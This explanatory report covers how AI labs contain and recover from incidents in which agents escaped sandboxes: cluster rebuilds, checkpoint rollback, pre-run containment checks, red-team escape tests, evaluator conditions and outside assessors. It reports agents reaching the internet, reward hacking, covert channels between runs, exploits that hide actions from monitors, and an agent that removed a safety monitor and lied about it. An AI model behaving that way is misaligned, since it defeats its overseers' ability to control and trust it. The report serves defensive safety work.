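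OpenAI reinstalled the machines that it knew agents had compromised. It also began rebuilding the whole cluster, the managed service that ran its containers, a database and the storage systems. Going beyond the known damage was sensible because agents with administrator rights could have made changes that nobody had found. During this work, OpenAI initially blocked outbound network access for all workloads in that research environment.

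The models took longer to contain. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using that family of research models were shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. On July 25, it stopped all training and inference related to the model behind most of the attack and to models derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had been receiving little traffic.

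OpenAI had therefore reported that the family was shut down six days before it found this checkpoint. Staff can use a list of known models to confirm that they have stopped every model on it, but not that the list is complete. The example laboratory makes two lists by different methods. The first comes from the signed manifests, which name each checkpoint's starting point, so a program can trace all the descendants of a suspect model. The second comes from the inference servers and records the hash of the weights they have loaded. If a model appears only on the second list, somebody forgot to register it. The Insider reports that OpenAI now constantly checks for models running outside Control Room.

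Encryption gives some protection against copies that both lists miss. OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began rekeying them, which normally means encrypting them again under new keys. If a company also withdraws the old key, nobody can load a forgotten copy encrypted with it. But a server that already has the weights in memory can keep using them, so someone still has to find that server.

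### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

A model keeps what it learned while a control was broken, even after the machines are rebuilt. If training rewarded it for exploiting the fault, the model may look for similar faults in the repaired environment. Rolling back the model means discarding the affected weights and resuming from an earlier checkpoint.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model was writing notes to imaginary reviewers. Anthropic reports that the model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding many caveats to its answers. The model would probably have learned the same habits again if Anthropic had not changed the training environments too.

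Anthropic lost only three days because it noticed the problem early. It did not detect a tendency to reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7, an earlier model, until late in training.

Before choosing a checkpoint, the laboratory uses its logs to find out when the control broke, which may have been long before the alert. A checkpoint from before the control broke cannot have learned to exploit that fault, although it may have learned similar behaviour elsewhere.

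The next step is to test checkpoints from before and after that date in sealed environments that contain an opening the model might exploit. If the behaviour grows steadily during training, the laboratory can find where it begins by repeatedly testing the middle checkpoint and discarding half of the remainder. For ten days of hourly checkpoints, 240 in all, this takes about eight rounds. The tests have to measure severity as well as frequency, since unauthorised communication between OpenAI's agents grew more serious without becoming much more common.

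A clean test result is weaker evidence than a date. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At the laboratory's 24,000 runs a day, that would be 240 incidents daily. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. So when the two methods disagree, the laboratory chooses the earlier checkpoint.

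It also removes from its training data the transcripts recorded while the fault was open, because a restored model could learn the same behaviour from them. Any other model that trained on those transcripts needs the same examination.

The laboratory can also keep the current weights and train the behaviour out. Anthropic found evidence that training environments designed for alignment can substantially reduce reward hacking. Further training keeps the work that a rollback would discard, but the laboratory must then judge whether the behaviour has disappeared or the model has only stopped showing it in tests. When a rollback would lose three days of a 30-day run, the example laboratory prefers the rollback.

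Sometimes there is no suitable checkpoint. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack went through reinforcement learning while the message board was open, so it may never have had a clean checkpoint from that stage. OpenAI will not resume training the model involved in the September escape and plans a new run with further alignment work instead.

The example laboratory locks its checkpoints for only 30 days, which is too short for a case like OpenAI's, where the first known warning sign came 90 days before the July 19 alert. The laboratory now keeps one checkpoint a week for a year, which takes up about 7.3 terabytes, and suspends all deletions as soon as a serious investigation begins.

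## Testing the controls, including those of outside partners

After an incident, a laboratory has to decide when its repaired environment is fit to use again. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on July 7 with a rebuilt package mirror, and by the next day agents had reached the internet through it. The example laboratory therefore tests its controls before a run starts, beginning with the checks that take the least effort.

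### Five checks before a run

The first check is a configuration review, in which a program reads the settings of the sandboxes, gateway, firewall and mirror from the running machines and compares them with the approved versions. This finds settings that someone has changed, but it misses mistakes in the approved versions and settings that have no effect, like Amazon's "no egress" label.

The second check therefore tries connections that should fail. A small program inside each new sandbox tries to connect to an outside address, look up an outside name, save a file on the mirror, request a package the mirror doesn't hold and contact a neighbouring sandbox. The outside target is a server the laboratory runs, so staff can see whether anything arrived. This matters for name lookups, which can carry data out even if the sandbox never gets a reply.

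The program also makes one permitted request. If that fails too, the sandbox may have no working network, in which case the refusals don't show that the controls work. The whole check takes about five seconds, which adds up to 33 hours a day across 24,000 hours of runs.

The third check runs a known solution to the task with only the tools and permissions the agent will have. Redwood Research's *Hugging Face incident* found that the agents that first tried to cheat through OpenAI's mirror had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Missing or broken tools had a similar effect during training, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

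Having a correct answer on file doesn't show that an agent can find it with the tools it has. In the September 20 escape, the agent had to identify the author of a blog post from clues, but its search tool returned nothing useful, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026). Running a solution through the same search tool might have exposed the problem.

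In the fourth check, the model that will be used in the run tries to break out of the sandbox. It first reads the configuration and lists possible weaknesses, then attempts to escape while staff watch, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The check takes place inside a second sandbox with no internet access. The laboratory builds this outer sandbox from different software, so that a single flaw does not let the model out of both.

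A model testing a sandbox may report no weaknesses because it is a poor tester or because it is holding back. To check for this, the laboratory plants a known weakness in some copies of the sandbox and sees whether the model reports it. The laboratory keeps transcripts of these tests out of the training data to avoid teaching models to escape.

Finally, the laboratory repeats the checks after every change, since a pass applies only to one combination of model, sandbox image, network rules and services. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its new controls as "defense in depth" in August. A month later, a model got out through one misconfigured service. During reinforcement learning, the weights change too often to run a supervised escape test after each change, sometimes every few minutes, so the laboratory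 runs that test daily and the connection check on every sandbox.

| Check | Result that blocks the run |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Any difference from the approved version |
| Forbidden connections | One succeeds, a refusal is missing from the log, or the permitted request fails |
| Known solution | It fails; the laboratory removes that task and runs the others |
| Supervised escape test | The model escapes, does something nobody can explain or misses the planted weakness |
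| Repetition | The last pass was for an earlier version of the system, or the daily escape test is overdue |

Only the person authorised to refuse runs may waive a result, and they must record the reason. According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI requires that it can always prevent a frontier model from gaining "unauthorized, arbitrary access to the live internet". Read literally, "arbitrary" might mean that the requirement does not cover a narrow route like the one in September, although OpenAI did pause training over it. The example laboratory's rule is stricter because a single forbidden connection blocks the run.

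### OpenAI's tests of its own containment

After the September escape, OpenAI assembled teams of agents to attack its research environments. The agents' goals were to reach the internet, cross an internal security boundary or exchange information between separated environments. They used OpenAI's models with the strongest hacking abilities, including the forthcoming GPT-6 Astra Cyber, and worked on isolated copies of the infrastructure. OpenAI gave them source code, settings and documents describing possible weaknesses. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that models process.

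The agents succeeded at all three. They found unknown flaws in open-source software and configuration errors in services that OpenAI runs itself, according to the company's statement in The Tribune. In *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, Trent (2026) mentions metrics, logging and DNS among the misconfigured services, and Kata Containers among the flawed isolation software.

| Class of finding | Repair |
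|---|---|
| Misconfigured services with a route to the internet | Tighter network restrictions |
| Flaws in virtual-machine software | Patches, and reports to the software's maintainers |
| A flaw in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool | New versions of Brotli and a public record of the flaw |
| Communication between separated runs through shared hardware | New monitoring checks for attempts to collaborate |

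For DNS, OpenAI had also added blocks at two independent layers and limited lookups to approved names and record types, Diario TI reports.

The Brotli flaw shows a limit of configuration reviews. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A review that compared installed software with the latest release would therefore have missed the flaw.

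The fix for communication through hardware only detects it and leaves the channel open. Besides the processor cache, researchers found three other channels in the tests, which used shared storage, processor time and a certificate cache. The danger seems modest for now, because in most of the tests researchers had told the agents which channel to use or given them a protocol, and most of the channels were slow and hard to use.

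In the same statement in The Tribune, OpenAI concluded that none of the routes it found was both trivial for agents to use and hidden from its monitors. It did not claim that there were no routes, and agents did reach the live internet in the tests.

OpenAI was judging its own work while its most advanced training was paused, and it resumed that training after 11 days. Its account is still credible in some respects, because the company published findings that reflect badly on it and outsiders can check the Brotli flaw. The tests were also demanding, since the agents had documents that a model in training would not normally have. Some trials assumed that an agent had already left its sandbox, evaded monitoring and taken full control of the host.

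In a review that ended in August, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions from OpenAI's monitoring. They also found two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents, CNA reports. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this. The Vanguard USA mentions a case, reported in October, in which a GPT-6 Astra agent removed a safety monitor during internal coding work and lied about it.

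Even a visible route is dangerous if nobody closes it in time. In September the monitors worked, but the run continued for more than two hours. The testing campaign provides good evidence about the flaws OpenAI found, but only weak evidence that no hidden route remains. OpenAI has reserved substantial computing power for continuous testing, according to a company announcement reproduced by ETV Bharat. It now includes the results in its safety cases, the structured arguments it uses to decide whether training and evaluation can proceed.

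### What a clean test proves

If each escape attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of seeing no escape in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When no escape is seen, the 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5 per cent, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/*n* when *n* is large, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

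| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the escape rate | Escapes this allows in 100,000 runs | Escapes this allows daily at the example laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 240 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 2.4 |

The last two columns assume that every run tries to escape. If only one run in 100 does, the numbers are a hundredth of those shown. But training can raise the share of runs that try, even if nobody changes the sandbox.

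The laboratory completes about 8.8 million runs a year. To show that it should expect less than one escape a year, even if every run included an attempt, it would need about 26 million attempts that all fail, which is as many as the runs it completes in three years. If an attempt succeeds, the laboratory repairs the flaw and restarts the count, because the earlier attempts tested the system as it was before the repair.

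Testing layers separately takes far fewer attempts than testing the whole system. Showing that a two-layer system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts takes 30,000 attempts on the whole system without a failure. With 300 failure-free attempts on each layer, the laboratory can put each failure rate below about 1 per cent and multiply the two to get a combined rate below about 1 in 10,000. OpenAI's trials that started with the sandbox already broken made this kind of testing possible. But the multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, so the laboratory also needs some attempts on the whole system to look for flaws that defeat both layers.

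The attempts are rarely independent, because copies of one model with the same instructions tend to try the same things. If 3,000 attempts amount to only 30 different approaches, the bound is closer to 10 per cent than to 0.1 per cent. The laboratory can vary the instructions, starting permissions and time allowed, but it can't be sure how many distinct approaches it has tested.

The figure is no longer valid for a more capable model, because *p* describes a particular model in a particular system. OpenAI's long-running model found a hole in a sandbox that had contained earlier models, and thousands more attempts by those models without an escape would not have predicted that. The figure is also no longer valid after a new service or network rule is introduced, since it can add a route that did not exist during the test. The same is true of a longer time limit, because an agent that fails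 to escape in one hour may succeed in ten.

### Anthropic's conditions for outside evaluators

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices. The practices apply in full when a partner runs cyber-related evaluations with its own sandboxes, agents or surrounding software. Anthropic says it follows them internally too.

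By default, the evaluation runs in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model's programming interface, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. The configuration must be verified before every evaluation. The partner also has the model probe the sandbox under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirms that each challenge is solvable in principle. The example laboratory's third and fourth checks follow these two steps.

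Every prompt has to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries as instructions. A monitor given this scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the exercise. If the model leaves the scope, the monitor alerts a person and ends the exercise.

Verification, instructions and monitoring can back each other up. In the partner environment that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet, verification could have found the connection before the run. If it had not, the model would still have had an instruction to stay off the internet, and a monitor could have checked its actions against that instruction. The instruction is probably the weakest of the three safeguards, since Claude Haiku 4.5 later submitted an online form after being told not to.

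Some evaluations need internet access, which the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's incident. For these, Anthropic will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its scope. Anthropic gives no figure for "reliably", so the decision depends on judgement. The conditions also require the configuration to be verified but don't specify which company must do it, which leaves room for another misunderstanding like the one in the original incidents.

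### Dividing responsibility in a contract

Evaluation partners often work for several developers, so one partner's mistake can affect them all. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Irregular was the testing company involved in incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that a misconfigured environment had let OpenAI's models reach the internet, where one exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target's. Anthropic had begun its own review six days earlier.

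A contract can prevent some of this by naming one party to operate each boundary and another to check it. Suppose the example laboratory agrees to test another developer's frontier model.

| Boundary | Who operates it | Who checks it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox and network | Laboratory | Developer | Connection tests against a server the developer runs |
| Model access and keys | Developer | Laboratory | A request with an expired key fails |
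| Scope of the exercise | Laboratory | Developer | Written approval of the exact prompt |
| Monitoring | Laboratory | Developer | A harmless staged violation raises an alert |
| Stopping the run | Both | Each tests the other's method | A timed drill |

The developer runs the model on its own servers, so it can cut off the output even if it cannot reach anyone at the laboratory. Either party may stop the exercise, but both must agree to restart it. The evaluation does not begin if any box in the table is empty or disputed.

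The contract should also set out what happens after a failure, including how long the laboratory keeps transcripts, how quickly it tells the developer and which of them contacts any outsider affected. A partner that finds a fault in a shared environment should have to warn all its clients promptly, even if its contracts with them are confidential. Making the operator of a boundary pay for its failures gives it a reason to be careful, but a small evaluator may be unable to pay for the harm. The developer therefore has reason to check the boundary itself, regardless of who is liable under the contract.

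### What independent assessors can see and publish

Outside reviewers can find faults that a company's own testers miss or prefer not to report. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher at OpenAI to examine its monitoring. According to The Straits Times, they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found weaknesses in the monitoring and a possible way for the company's coding agents to bypass restrictions and act with their users' full permissions.

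OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The company could redact sensitive information, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what it had removed. METR had better terms earlier in the year, when it assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. Without such a statement, a reader cannot tell whether a reassuring summary leaves out the worst finding.

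In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16 the company announced agreements with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings. The resources available to assessors depend on the assignment and can include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

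Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such attempts. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of the company's alignment evaluations. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

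These subjects are useful, but as OpenAI describes them, none of the four assignments directly tests the company's sandboxes or network. A second METR assessment would cover monitoring if the two organisations agree on its scope. The blogger thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assignments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

The assessors also see less than an employee would. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that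 no standards for such arrangements exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its arrangements with assessors.

Without access to Slack, an assessor judging containment could read the source code and still miss staff warnings like the ones that never reached the leaders behind OpenAI's July restart.

Apollo's publication terms, which thezvi quotes, are more generous than those of the summer review. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

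Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they shared information improperly in an outside collaboration. Justified or not, the dismissals may make other employees reluctant to speak to assessors. The right to report a refusal gives some protection, but only for questions that an assessor knows to ask.

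Developers also choose who assesses them. ITPro notes that Anthropic has arranged for specialists from the consultancy Accenture to work as evaluators within the company. It also relays a report that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. An assessor that depends on a developer's invitation has a reason to avoid upsetting the developer, even if no contract restricts what the assessor publishes.

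### The added risk of giving assessors access

Each assessor adds risk, because an attacker could steal their account or they could take secrets to a competitor. The Straits Times reports that AI companies have raised the concern about competitors. OpenAI's summer reviewers worked under escort on company devices that never left the building. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists protocols for a secure on-site environment, conflicts of interest and cool-off periods.

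Some of these precautions, such as a company device with a complete log, limit theft without hindering the review. An escort could hinder it, because employees may speak less freely in front of one. The company could let assessors interview employees in private and still control which documents they take out.

The access an assessor needs also depends on the question. An assessor studying a model's hidden motives may need its weights and training records, while one testing containment can often work on a sealed copy of the environment, without secret weights or real credentials, and use a publicly available model as the attacker. The assessor can also make further attempts with a stronger private model, through an interface that never exposes its weights.

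The example laboratory hires an outside tester on these terms for one week a year. The tester's account can read the network settings and start test sandboxes, and it expires on the last day. The settings stay on the laboratory's machines because they would help an attacker. But the tester may publish any finding 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the laboratory has fixed the fault.
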